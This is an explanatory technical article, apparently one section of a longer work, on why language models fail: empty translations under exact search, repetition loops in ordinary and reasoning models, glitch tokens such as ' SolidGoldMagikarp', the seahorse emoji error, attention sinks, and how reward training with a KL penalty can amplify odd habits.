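The usual search methods worked only because they often failed to find the most probable translation. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, and the end-of-reply token is rarely the most probable first token, so the output is rarely empty. A larger network still assigned the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences. For sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was almost always empty.

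Banning very short translations didn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were only 30% to 50% as long. Dividing each translation's score by its length, a common correction, fixed the lengths. But on the sentences for which they could run this test, exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU, still below the 37.0 of plain beam search.

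They take this as evidence of a serious fault in the model. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) instead blame the practice of searching for a single best translation. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from systems that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. Depending on the language pair and test set, between 3% and 33% of sentences got an empty translation at least once. Those sentences got an average of 1.2 empty translations per 1,000 draws. The random translations were also about the right length, whereas those from beam search were usually too short.

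Both sides seem partly right. A human translator almost never returns a blank translation, so a model that produces one blank in a thousand is making an error. The error is small, but exact search turns it into a failure on half the sentences. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz about the remedy, but argues that explaining why a model's most probable outputs are bad is more useful than pointing out that even these outputs are improbable.

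A single random translation is usually worse than the one from beam search, so Eikema and Aziz used random draws differently. They drew 30 translations, y₁ to y₃₀, and returned the candidate h from that set with the highest average similarity to the draws:

(1/30) × Σₛ similarity(yₛ, h)

An empty translation resembles none of the others, so the method doesn't choose it even if it is among the 30. In tests on new text, the method scored 26.0 for Nepali and Sinhala on METEOR, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 24.3 for beam search. For German, it scored 34.4, compared with 37.1 for beam search. It requires 30 translations and about 900 comparisons for each sentence.

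### Greedy text and human text

The problem is clearer when the model has no source sentence to follow. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a text as looping if it ended with at least three repeats of a phrase of two or more tokens. They also measured the text's perplexity under GPT-2 itself, which is low if the model gives every token a high probability.

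| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search (16 partial texts) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random draw from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Random draw, temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Random draw from the top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top 40 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

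A perplexity of 1.50 corresponds to an average probability of about two thirds per token. For human text, the average is about one twelfth. People often choose words to which the model gives fairly low probabilities, so a method that always maximises probability can't produce similar text. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that people choose such words because they avoid stating the obvious.

Beam search looks better than greedy decoding in the table partly because its texts are shorter. In one test, the prompt for GPT-2 Large was a news story about unicorns. When beam search kept 32 partial texts at each step, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When the search was more thorough, keeping 64 or more, the model wrote nothing after the prompt.

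Holtzman and colleagues doubted that larger models trained with the same objective would solve this. Several models trained to follow instructions now rarely loop, even with greedy decoding. But that training adds examples and rewards to the original objective, so the improvement doesn't prove Holtzman and colleagues wrong.

### When an absurd token gets through

Drawing from the whole vocabulary nearly eliminated the loops but made the text incoherent. Suppose that 50,000 tokens would be absurd at any given point in a text and that the model gives each of them a probability of one in 50 million. Their combined probability is 0.1% per step, so a text of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one absurd token.

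An absurd token can make later text worse because it becomes part of the context. GPT-2's randomly sampled continuations had a higher perplexity than human text, which Holtzman and colleagues attribute to unlikely tokens creating contexts from which the model can't easily recover. In a story about stranded whales, random sampling produced the made-up word "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird.

Improbable tokens could explain Grok's word salad, but ordinary sampling seems unlikely to produce text that garbled. GPT-2's randomly sampled texts drifted off topic, but most of their sentences were grammatical, whereas Grok's reply about a PDF file was ungrammatical from the start. A much higher temperature or a fault that corrupted the logits would probably explain that reply better.

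Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, but no single k suits every position. After "She bought a", hundreds of words may be reasonable, so a small k makes the text bland. After "the United States of", one token has nearly all the probability, so a large k keeps many bad ones. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling because it adjusts the number of tokens to the distribution.

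*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) offers a theoretical reason why such cuts work. It proves that discarding all tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur at that point. However, a possible token may still be a poor choice, and the cut may also remove good but rare tokens.

### Why a loop keeps going

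Once a language model starts repeating a phrase, it tends to continue. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a phrase rises each time it recurs in the text. This held for most of the phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones.

Small increases in the probability of each token make a whole sentence much more likely to repeat. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, a random draw repeats the entire sentence with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. This rises to 90% at 0.99 per token and 99% at 0.999. The expected number of further repeats in a row rises from about 0.5 to 9 and then 100. A sampler that could easily have left the loop after the first repeat is therefore unlikely to leave it a few repeats later.

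Researchers have proposed several circuits that could cause repetition. Induction heads are an obvious candidate because they copy whatever followed an earlier match, and each repeat gives them another match with the same continuation. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) attributes another proposal to Hiraoka and Inui, involving "repetition neurons", single units that become more active with each repeat.

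Mahaut and Franzon asked whether one mechanism could explain all loops. They cut 16,000 sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia models continue the fragments with greedy decoding. In 82% of cases, the continuation fell into a repeating cycle. They then made a second set of prompts by writing out each repeated passage twice, to induce the model to copy it. Both sets led to exactly the same loops.

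The internal activity differed, however. After a natural prompt, the 1.4-billion-weight model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the start. After a prompt that already contained repeats, the probability started low but climbed quickly. Mahaut and Franzon also estimated which next token each attention head favoured. Two heads favoured the looping tokens in both cases, but after natural prompts they reached full strength only at the second cycle, when the text contained something to copy. Most of the other heads also favoured the looping tokens to some extent after natural prompts. When the prompt already contained repeats, most of these heads contributed little, and a few favoured tokens that would have ended the loop.

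These measurements show which tokens the heads favour, not what would happen without those heads, so they are weaker evidence about causes. Still, they suggest that many small contributions start a natural loop and that copying circuits contribute later. If so, switching off the induction heads might shorten some loops without preventing them.

Even networks trained on the same corpus differ in how easily they get stuck repeating themselves, as Vera Zúñiga's census of models run without prompts showed.

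### From invention to repetition

Lack of knowledge may be one cause of repetition. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) wrote 95 list questions with few right answers and asked for 25 items each time. One prompt asked for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Once a model runs out of right answers, it must stop, invent items or repeat earlier ones. The researchers labelled each item as correct, invented or repeated.

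Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more. Longer pretraining also led to more invention and less repetition, as did training to follow instructions in most cases. Llama 3 with 70 billion weights was an exception. Its instruction-trained version gave fewer items of every kind because it tended to stop early or change the subject. When the researchers asked about people who don't exist, the share of invented items rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion weights to over 30% in larger ones. Readers notice a plausible false name less easily than a loop.

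Within a single reply, correct items usually came first, then invented ones, then repeats. Some of this order follows from the labelling, because a model can repeat only what it has already written. The comparison between models doesn't have this weakness. The decline also appears to be gradual, since in biographies of little-known people the models first reworded earlier statements and later copied them exactly.

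The pattern doesn't seem to depend on the artificial request for 25 items. When the prompt left the number open, the larger Pythia models averaged 9.7 repeats and 6.2 inventions, compared with 16.4 and 2.9 for the smaller ones. Telling the instruction-trained models to list only facts they were certain of made nearly all of them invent more.

### Reasoning models that go in circles

Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. For each problem, the researchers generated 20 replies at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per reply. A reply counted as looping if it contained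 the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

Worked math solutions naturally reuse long expressions, so the rule for identifying loops has to be strict. The table shows the share of replies at temperature zero that count as looping under this rule and under a looser one. The researchers read replies that only the looser rule had caught, and nearly all were harmless.

| Model | 30 tokens, 20 times | 10 tokens, 10 times |
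|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 74% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 64% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 84% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 72% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 49% |

OpenThinker3-1.5B learned by distillation, which means it trained on reasoning that QwQ-32B had written. The student looped in 30% of its replies, compared with 4% for the teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. The teacher's text can't be the whole explanation, though it may contain the restatements and fresh starts that develop into loops.

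OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems. The researchers ranked the 15 problems in each contest by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. At temperature zero, the model looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because hard problems may also lead to longer reasoning, which leaves more room for a loop to start.

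The Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often reached the answer and then kept generating statements that they were about to present it. This kind of loop can occur only if the model solves the problem.

### One easy step against many hard ones

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning could produce loops. In the simpler one, the model chooses between an easy step that leads back, such as restating the problem, and a hard step that makes progress. They call the result "risk aversion", although it requires nothing like fear in the model.

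Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct hard step. In every situation, the training text takes the correct hard step with probability 1 − p and the easy step with probability p. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them. Let q₀ be its probability for the easy step and qᵢ its probability for hard step i. Over all the training text, the easy step has a frequency of p and each hard step a frequency of (1 − p)/n. Training therefore maximises

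p × log q₀ + Σᵢ ((1 − p)/n) × log qᵢ

while the probabilities must add up to 1. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one step to another can't help. This requires the ratio of frequency to probability to be the same for every step. The frequencies and the probabilities both add up to 1, so the ratio must be 1, and

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step has probability 0.3 and each hard step has 0.7/5, or 0.14. The learner still gives moving forward a total probability of 0.7, as in the training text. But greedy decoding compares individual steps, so it picks the easy one, returns to the same choice and picks it again. With only two hard steps, each would have probability 0.35 and greedy decoding would move forward, though it would often choose the wrong hard step. The empty translations arose in a similar way, because the probability was split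 among so many good options that one bad option was more likely than any of them.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks on walks through a simple graph. A start node leads to a junction with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. The training walks moved forward with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the path at the junction is hard to learn, and with greedy decoding the network mostly bounced between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, compared with 20% for a blind choice of path. When the paths were shorter, and so the choice easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared. (A mistake in the original training code affected these experiments, and the figures here come from the repeated runs.)

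A case from a real model fits this account. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on a problem about pairs of letters, repeating that each pair is in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its working just before the final loop, then had both this student model and its teacher continue from there five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. The researchers also drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7, and GPT-5 found useful ideas in 34 of the teacher's and 1 of the student's. This is only one problem, but it suggests that the student gave the useful steps too little probability.

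### The same small error again and again

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the graph task, the training walks picked one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and started again if it was wrong. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05 either way, and it tended to favour the same paths each time it returned to the junction. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so these slight preferences led the network to repeat the same paths. On average, it visited its most frequent path about 12 times, and it reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

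The errors must come partly from what the network has learned, not just from copying its earlier choice. Its second-ranked path also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, and greedy decoding never takes that path, so the network had no earlier choice of it to copy. In a real solution, this could look like OpenThinker3-1.5B's attempt to count numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, ran into a contradiction, started again and repeated the mistake several times.

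Self-reinforcement can make either kind of loop worse. When the researchers added a pure loop to one in every thousand training walks, the network's probability of jumping back rose towards 100% as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed about constant. A small amount of repetition in the training text may therefore have little effect until the model starts repeating itself.

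### Do larger models loop less?

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) disagree with Pipis and colleagues about the role of model size. They built 700 tasks to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes, and found no significant link between looping and either size or distillation. One distilled model with 8 billion weights looped on 15% of the tasks, compared with 29% for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model of the same size.

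Their figures look less contradictory if we separate loops of digits from loops of statements.

| Model | Loops of digits | Loops of statements |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |

In both families, loops of statements became rarer as the models grew, which agrees with Pipis and colleagues, but loops of digits did not. Three sizes per family are too few for a firm conclusion, but counting both kinds together may have hidden the decline in loops of statements. Models without reasoning training also often produced loops of digits but rarely loops of statements. Some decimal expansions repeat, so a model that computes one correctly also fills its context with repeated digits.

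The tasks are deliberately extreme, with instructions to write out every step, so these rates don't predict ordinary use. The same models looped in at most 10% of cases on the 2025 AIME problems. Two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, looped on about 5% of the extreme tasks when they reasoned before answering.

To study how loops of statements begin, Duan and colleagues also grouped a model's sentences by its internal activity. They found that the model was already cycling through the same few groups before it repeated any wording. At this stage, its written reasoning is full of fresh starts such as "But" and "Wait", and those words receive an unusually large share of its attention. Once exact repetition begins, the repeated wording fills the recent text, where the model's attention is strongest anyway. In Pipis and colleagues' example with the letters, the model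 similarly went from rewording one fact to copying it.

### What the remedies repair

Raising the temperature is the usual advice, and it works well for small errors. In the graph task with five equally likely paths, the success rate rose to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the walks were as short as those in the training data. With a hard step at the junction, the improvement was only partial, because randomness got the network out of the loop without helping it choose the right path. Even when the training walks had included some exploration of wrong paths, the network succeeded in 72% of tests at temperature 1, and its walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

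Higher temperatures can also make answers to factual questions worse. In tests by Ivgi and colleagues, raising the temperature replaced repeated items with made-up ones and reduced the number of correct items. Top-p sampling had the same effect. An operator who judges a setting only by the number of loops may therefore choose one that makes the answers worse. Raising the temperature may not stop the loops either, since Duan and colleagues found that loops of digits persisted even at temperature 1.

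A repetition penalty lowers the logits of tokens that already occur in the text. In the toy model from the beginning, the logits are 3 for "mat", 2 for "chair" and 0 for "cheese". If "mat" has already appeared, subtracting 1.5 from its logit lowers its probability from 70.5% to 35%, so greedy decoding now picks "chair". The penalty also raises "cheese" from 3.5% to 8%, although the word fits the sentence no better than before. It directly counteracts self-reinforcement, but it also penalizes names, brackets in a program and digits that have to recur. These studies don't show how much harm this does in practice, because Ivgi and colleagues left penalties to later work and Pipis and colleagues switched them off.

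Training can address the probabilities themselves. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) describes one method, unlikelihood training, which adds a term to the usual loss at each step:

loss = −log p(correct token) − α × Σ log(1 − p(c))

The sum runs over unwanted tokens c, such as ones that have already appeared, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 × α to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds only about 0.1 × α. The method therefore mainly corrects strong tendencies to repeat. But people repeat many words for good reasons, so lowering the probability of those words could make the model worse at predicting real text. Li and colleagues saw this kind of decline when they blocked attention to repeated words during training.

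Changing the training examples may be a gentler fix. In the graph task with equally likely paths, Pipis and colleagues made the training walks slightly less likely to take a path they had already tried. Reducing that path's probability by 0.1 stopped greedy decoding from revisiting any path and raised the success rate to 100%. They suggest making similar changes to the reasoning that student models learn from, or adding short hints at points that are hard for the student. Their study did not test either idea on a full-sized reasoning model.

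Software can also watch for a loop and intervene. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score xᵢ for how loop-like the model's internal activity looks. They then kept a running total,

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

where r is the average score in normal text. An alarm goes off if the total stays above a limit for several sentences. For one model with 14 billion weights, this caught 76% of statement loops, on average about 1,900 tokens before the exact repetition began, but it also raised false alarms on 28% of normal replies. If 50 replies in 1,000 loop, that means 38 correct alarms and 266 false ones. Such an alarm is too unreliable to justify discarding a reply, though it might be good enough to trigger a brief rise in temperature.

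## Why can a single word or symbol derail a model?

A single string can trigger a failure. In early 2023, when a user asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the string), it replied "distribute". The problem starts with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build it before they train the model, often from different text than they use for training.

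### A vocabulary older than the model

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, finds the most common pair of neighbours in a sample of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. If "abc" is common in the sample, the procedure may first create "ab" and then "abc". The token "ab" stays in the vocabulary even if it rarely appears in the sample without a "c". For example, GPT-2's vocabulary has " TheNitrome" as token 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" as token 42,090.

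A string can get its own token if it appears often enough, even if it appears in very few documents. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several Swiss German tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to one file, a list of solutions to a word game.

According to *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, GPT-2's strange tokens have similar origins. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were the usernames of prolific members of a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one post at a time. Other tokens came from game logs and a web shop's product data. *Anomalous tokens might disproportionately affect complex language tasks* points out that developers often leave the counting forum out of the training text because of its low quality. The vocabulary then contains tokens that the model has almost no examples of.

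### The strings GPT-3 couldn't repeat

The network represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers that it looks up whenever the token appears in the input. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped these embeddings and looked for the token nearest the centre of each group. The same few odd strings kept turning up, and many of them had embeddings close to the average of all 50,257.

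Rumbelow and Watkins then set the temperature to zero and asked a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to repeat the strings. It replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out unrelated words or produced insults. One string got the reply "You are a banana." Some prompts got different replies on different runs, which shouldn't happen at temperature zero. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several tokens had nearly equal logits, so tiny rounding errors determined which one was chosen.

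Rumbelow and Watkins put every token in the vocabulary into a request of this kind. GPT-3 failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT failed on 374 of those. They classed 133 of the 374 as truly weird. The others were mostly word fragments, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". OpenAI seemed to have patched ChatGPT by 14 February 2023. But in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison reports that in June GPT-4 still read " davidjl", part of another counter's username, as "jndl" or "JDL".

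Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that these tokens, now usually called glitch tokens, had played very little part in training. *Glitch Token Catalog* supports this. Many of the GPT-2 tokens it lists as rarest in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, are known glitch tokens.

### What training does to an unused token

A token has two roles, because the network both reads and writes it. Let eⱼ be the embedding that represents token j in the input, and uⱼ the list of numbers that the output layer uses to score it. If h is the network's final internal state, the logit of token j is the product uⱼ · h. A simple training step at one position in the text changes uⱼ by

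−η × (pⱼ − yⱼ) × h

where η is the step size, pⱼ is the probability of token j, and yⱼ is 1 if j is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, every step lowers its logit a little. By contrast, eⱼ gets a learning signal only when token j appears in the input. If it never does, eⱼ stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a small pull towards zero at each step. The later layers have not learned to handle either, so the token is an out-of-distribution input even in an otherwise ordinary sentence.

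This explanation needs a correction for GPT-2, which uses the same embedding table for input and output. A commenter on *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* pointed out that training does move the embedding of an unused token in this case, but only to make the token less likely as output. In the largest GPT-2 model, the odd tokens lay unusually far from the average embedding rather than close to it.

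Geometry may explain why a model can't write some of these tokens. Suppose that the output vector of a token lies halfway between those of two others, a and b. Its logit is then

½ (a · h) + ½ (b · h)

which can't be higher than both of theirs. Greedy decoding will therefore practically never pick it. The same is true of any token whose vector lies inside the cloud formed by the others. *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* describes a test with random internal states. 510 tokens never came out on top, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 84 more of the 133 weird ones. With random embeddings, every token came out at least 16 times. This accounts for the failure to repeat the string, though not for the insults, and 48 of the weird tokens need some other explanation.

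### How to find them

Land and Bartolo automated the search. If a model has separate tables for reading and writing, they look for input embeddings with a small norm, meaning that the numbers in them are close to zero. If it has only one table, they average the vectors of tokens known to be unused, which gives a reference vector r, and compute

distance = 1 − (uⱼ · r) / (‖uⱼ‖ × ‖r‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the norm. A distance near zero means that token j's vector points the same way as those of the unused tokens. They then test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with prompts that should make the model repeat the token. A token counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% in all of them.

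The training text of the open model OLMo is public, so the indicators could be checked against it. They closely followed how often each token occurred in that text. Prompting OLMo with every token confirmed 191 problem tokens. Testing only the 2% that the indicators ranked as most suspect confirmed 175 of them, so this shortcut misses few.

| Model | Source of the tokenizer | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
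|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,277 | 14 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 | 32,000 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 128,256 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 151,646 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | Gemma | 256,000 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | Gemma | 256,000 | 800 |

The first four rows are the most useful for finding the cause. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text. It has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed in GPT-2. Pythia's developers used the same text for the tokenizer and the model, and only 14 tokens failed. OLMo has nearly the same vocabulary as Pythia but was trained on different text, and 178 tokens failed.

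Land and Bartolo could only test models whose weights aren't public by asking them to repeat suspect strings. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of these, and some of their replies degraded into repetitive text. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer with its own glitch tokens, several of which apparently come from Chinese advertisements.

Embedding indicators depend on details such as weight decay, so Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search by the model's uncertainty instead. They ask the model to repeat a token t and compute the entropy of its next-token probabilities,

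H(t) = −Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

which is zero if one token has all the probability and 6.9 if a thousand tokens share it equally. Computing this for a whole vocabulary is slow. From one token, the program therefore uses the slope of H to estimate the entropy of the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings, tests the eight most promising, and continues from the one with the highest entropy. Over ten models, on average 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it proposed were real glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method found.

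### Repair by cutting the word differently

If the fault lies in one token, the model may handle the same text correctly when it is split into different tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *GlitchPatch* that one model described "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts. The model described the library correctly when the string had a space in it.

Deleting the rule that forms a bad token can break other tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fix repaired about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300 others. A tokenizer can need a bad token to build a good one. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's tokenizer needs the faulty token "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure".

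Tang and colleagues therefore leave the tokenizer unchanged and replace glitch tokens after it has split the text. For each glitch token, their program lists other ways to build the same bytes from normal tokens, tests the most promising on the model, and stores the best in a table. When a user's text contains a listed token, the software swaps in the replacement. This repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average across ten models. No normal token got worse, because the method changes only the listed tokens.

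These figures use a very broad definition. Tang and colleagues count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. By that standard Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 glitch tokens, compared with the 556 that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. For about a quarter of the 22,026, the model fails only the counting test. A more practical test used 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models. The repair raised the models' accuracy at copying text exactly from 39.5% to 65.7%, so many failures remained. The table also has to be rebuilt for every new version of a model, which took up to about two hours on eight processors.

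It is less clear how common the problem is in the newest commercial models. Tang and colleagues write that it persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they rely on online forum posts. The GPT-6 post describes an endless repetition loop, which can occur without a glitch token.

### Is this bad data?

None of the four defects in training examples describes " SolidGoldMagikarp" well. Cleaning the data caused the problem by removing the counting forum's text from the training set while keeping the old vocabulary. A model trained on that text would presumably have learned the forum members' names.

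The token is missing from the training text, which could be called a coverage gap, but a developer can fix the problem without adding text. If the developer leaves the token out of the vocabulary, the tokenizer will spell the name with smaller, familiar pieces. Retokenising works, which suggests that the models can often handle the string itself. "Engineering mismatch" therefore seems the best name for the problem, although it doesn't explain every count in the table. Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, even though their vocabularies are the same size, perhaps because larger models learn more from a few examples.

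Mismatches can also affect ordinary input. Land and Bartolo found that the tab and carriage return characters look untrained in GPT-2, probably because its developers processed training text differently from user input. Windows text files normally have a carriage return at the end of every line. Land and Bartolo recommend processing text identically at every stage and checking for under-trained tokens after a small trial run.

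### The seahorse emoji

A model can also fail when its answer would require a token that doesn't exist. There is no seahorse emoji, and in September 2025 people noticed that ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, couldn't handle a request for one. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025) credits the discovery to a post on X from 6 September. In one exchange that a user published, GPT-5 offered a unicorn, a dragon, a shrimp and a horse, retracted each one, and ended with a jellyfish.

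Theia Vogel wrote the best-known analysis of the seahorse emoji error. No such emoji exists, and a proposal to add one failed in 2018. *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025) quotes her two suggestions for why models treat it as real. The training text may include claims from the many people who wrongly remember the emoji, or models may generalise from the many other sea animals that do have one. If generalisation alone is enough to cause the error, removing the false claims from the training text wouldn't fix it.

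A false belief would normally produce one wrong sentence, so it doesn't fully explain the stammering. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* presents Brian Huang's further explanation. To write a token, the network has to build an internal state that resembles the token's output vector. For a seahorse emoji, it builds something like "seahorse" plus "emoji", but the output layer has no matching token.

In a toy model, each vector has three numbers, one each for "sea", "horse" and "emoji". Suppose the internal state is (1.1, 1, 2).

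| Candidate | Output vector | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 3.1 | 44% |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 3.0 | 40% |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 2.1 | 16% |
| Seahorse emoji | (1, 1, 1) would give 4.1 | none | none |

Softmax divides all the probability among the tokens that exist, so the model outputs a fish or horse emoji, which becomes part of the text. When a fish appears where a seahorse was promised, a correction is a likely continuation. The correction leads to a new attempt, in which the model builds much the same internal state and again has no seahorse emoji to output. Each wrong emoji repeats the pattern of attempt and correction, and this self-reinforcement may help keep it going.

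This account fits the symptoms well and explains why the wrong answers are mostly sea animals or relatives of the horse. It doesn't predict how long a model will keep trying, which presumably depends on the probability it assigns to the sentence "there is no seahorse emoji" after a few failures. Later training could raise that probability without changing the output layer, so the behaviour of GPT-5 in 2025 is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

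### One word, many times

Even an ordinary token can derail a model if it is repeated enough times in a row. When asked to repeat one word indefinitely, some models do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. Yona and colleagues (2025) attribute this to attention sinks.

Softmax makes the attention weights of each head add up to 1, so a head must put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. In practice, much of this spare attention goes to the first token, which acts as a sink. The network has to recognise which token came first to use this sink, and repeating one word many times can interfere with that.

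An attention head's output for a token is a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token it can see:

output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, with Σᵢ aᵢ = 1

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value. In the first layer of a model with rotary position embedding, the rotations change queries and keys but not values, so every vᵢ in a run of identical tokens is the same v. The attention output is a weighted average of these values, so it is also v, whatever the weights are. The next step of the computation therefore receives the same input for a repeated token as it would if that token came first.

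If other text comes before the run, the match is only approximate, but it improves as the run gets longer. With 20 other tokens first and equal attention to all tokens, ten repeats receive 33% of the attention and a thousand receive 98%. A network that recognises the first token by this signature would treat the repeated words as sinks too. They would then draw attention away from the user's instruction, and the next-token logits would no longer depend properly on that instruction.

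The argument doesn't apply to every model. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) trace GPT-2's sink partly to how its first layer transforms position information. GPT-2 adds a separate code for each position to the token's embedding, so the thousandth copy of a word differs from the first before any attention is applied. A repeated word should therefore resemble the first token less in GPT-2 than in a model with rotary embedding.

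## How does later training give a sound model strange habits?

Glitch tokens come from choices made before training, but a model can also pick up odd behaviour after pretraining has gone well. Post-training uses two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Both can give a working model habits nobody intended, such as mentioning goblins in answers about other subjects.

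### Reward minus distance

Reinforcement learning of this kind usually maximises

average reward − β × D

where D measures how far the model has moved from the model it started as. If π(y) is the trained model's probability for a reply y, and π₀(y) is the starting model's, D is the average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over the replies that the trained model writes. This is known as the KL divergence, and it is zero if the two models are identical. β sets the strength of the penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off as a budget, in which training maximises the reward while D stays below a fixed limit.

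The penalty is there because the starting model already writes readable text, and the reward may not measure readability. In the ideal case, training ends with

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where r(y) is the reward for reply y. Suppose the starting model writes a plain answer 99% of the time and adds an odd flourish 1% of the time. The answers are equally good, but the scoring program gives the flourish an extra 0.2 points.

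| Penalty strength β | Answers with the flourish after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 35.5% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% |

The scoring error hardly matters when the penalty is strong, but under a weak penalty the flourish dominates despite scoring only slightly higher. Real training usually stops before it reaches this ideal solution, so the table shows only the direction in which training pushes the model. The formula also implies that reward training amplifies what the model already writes occasionally, since a reply with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

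### Higher scores, worse text

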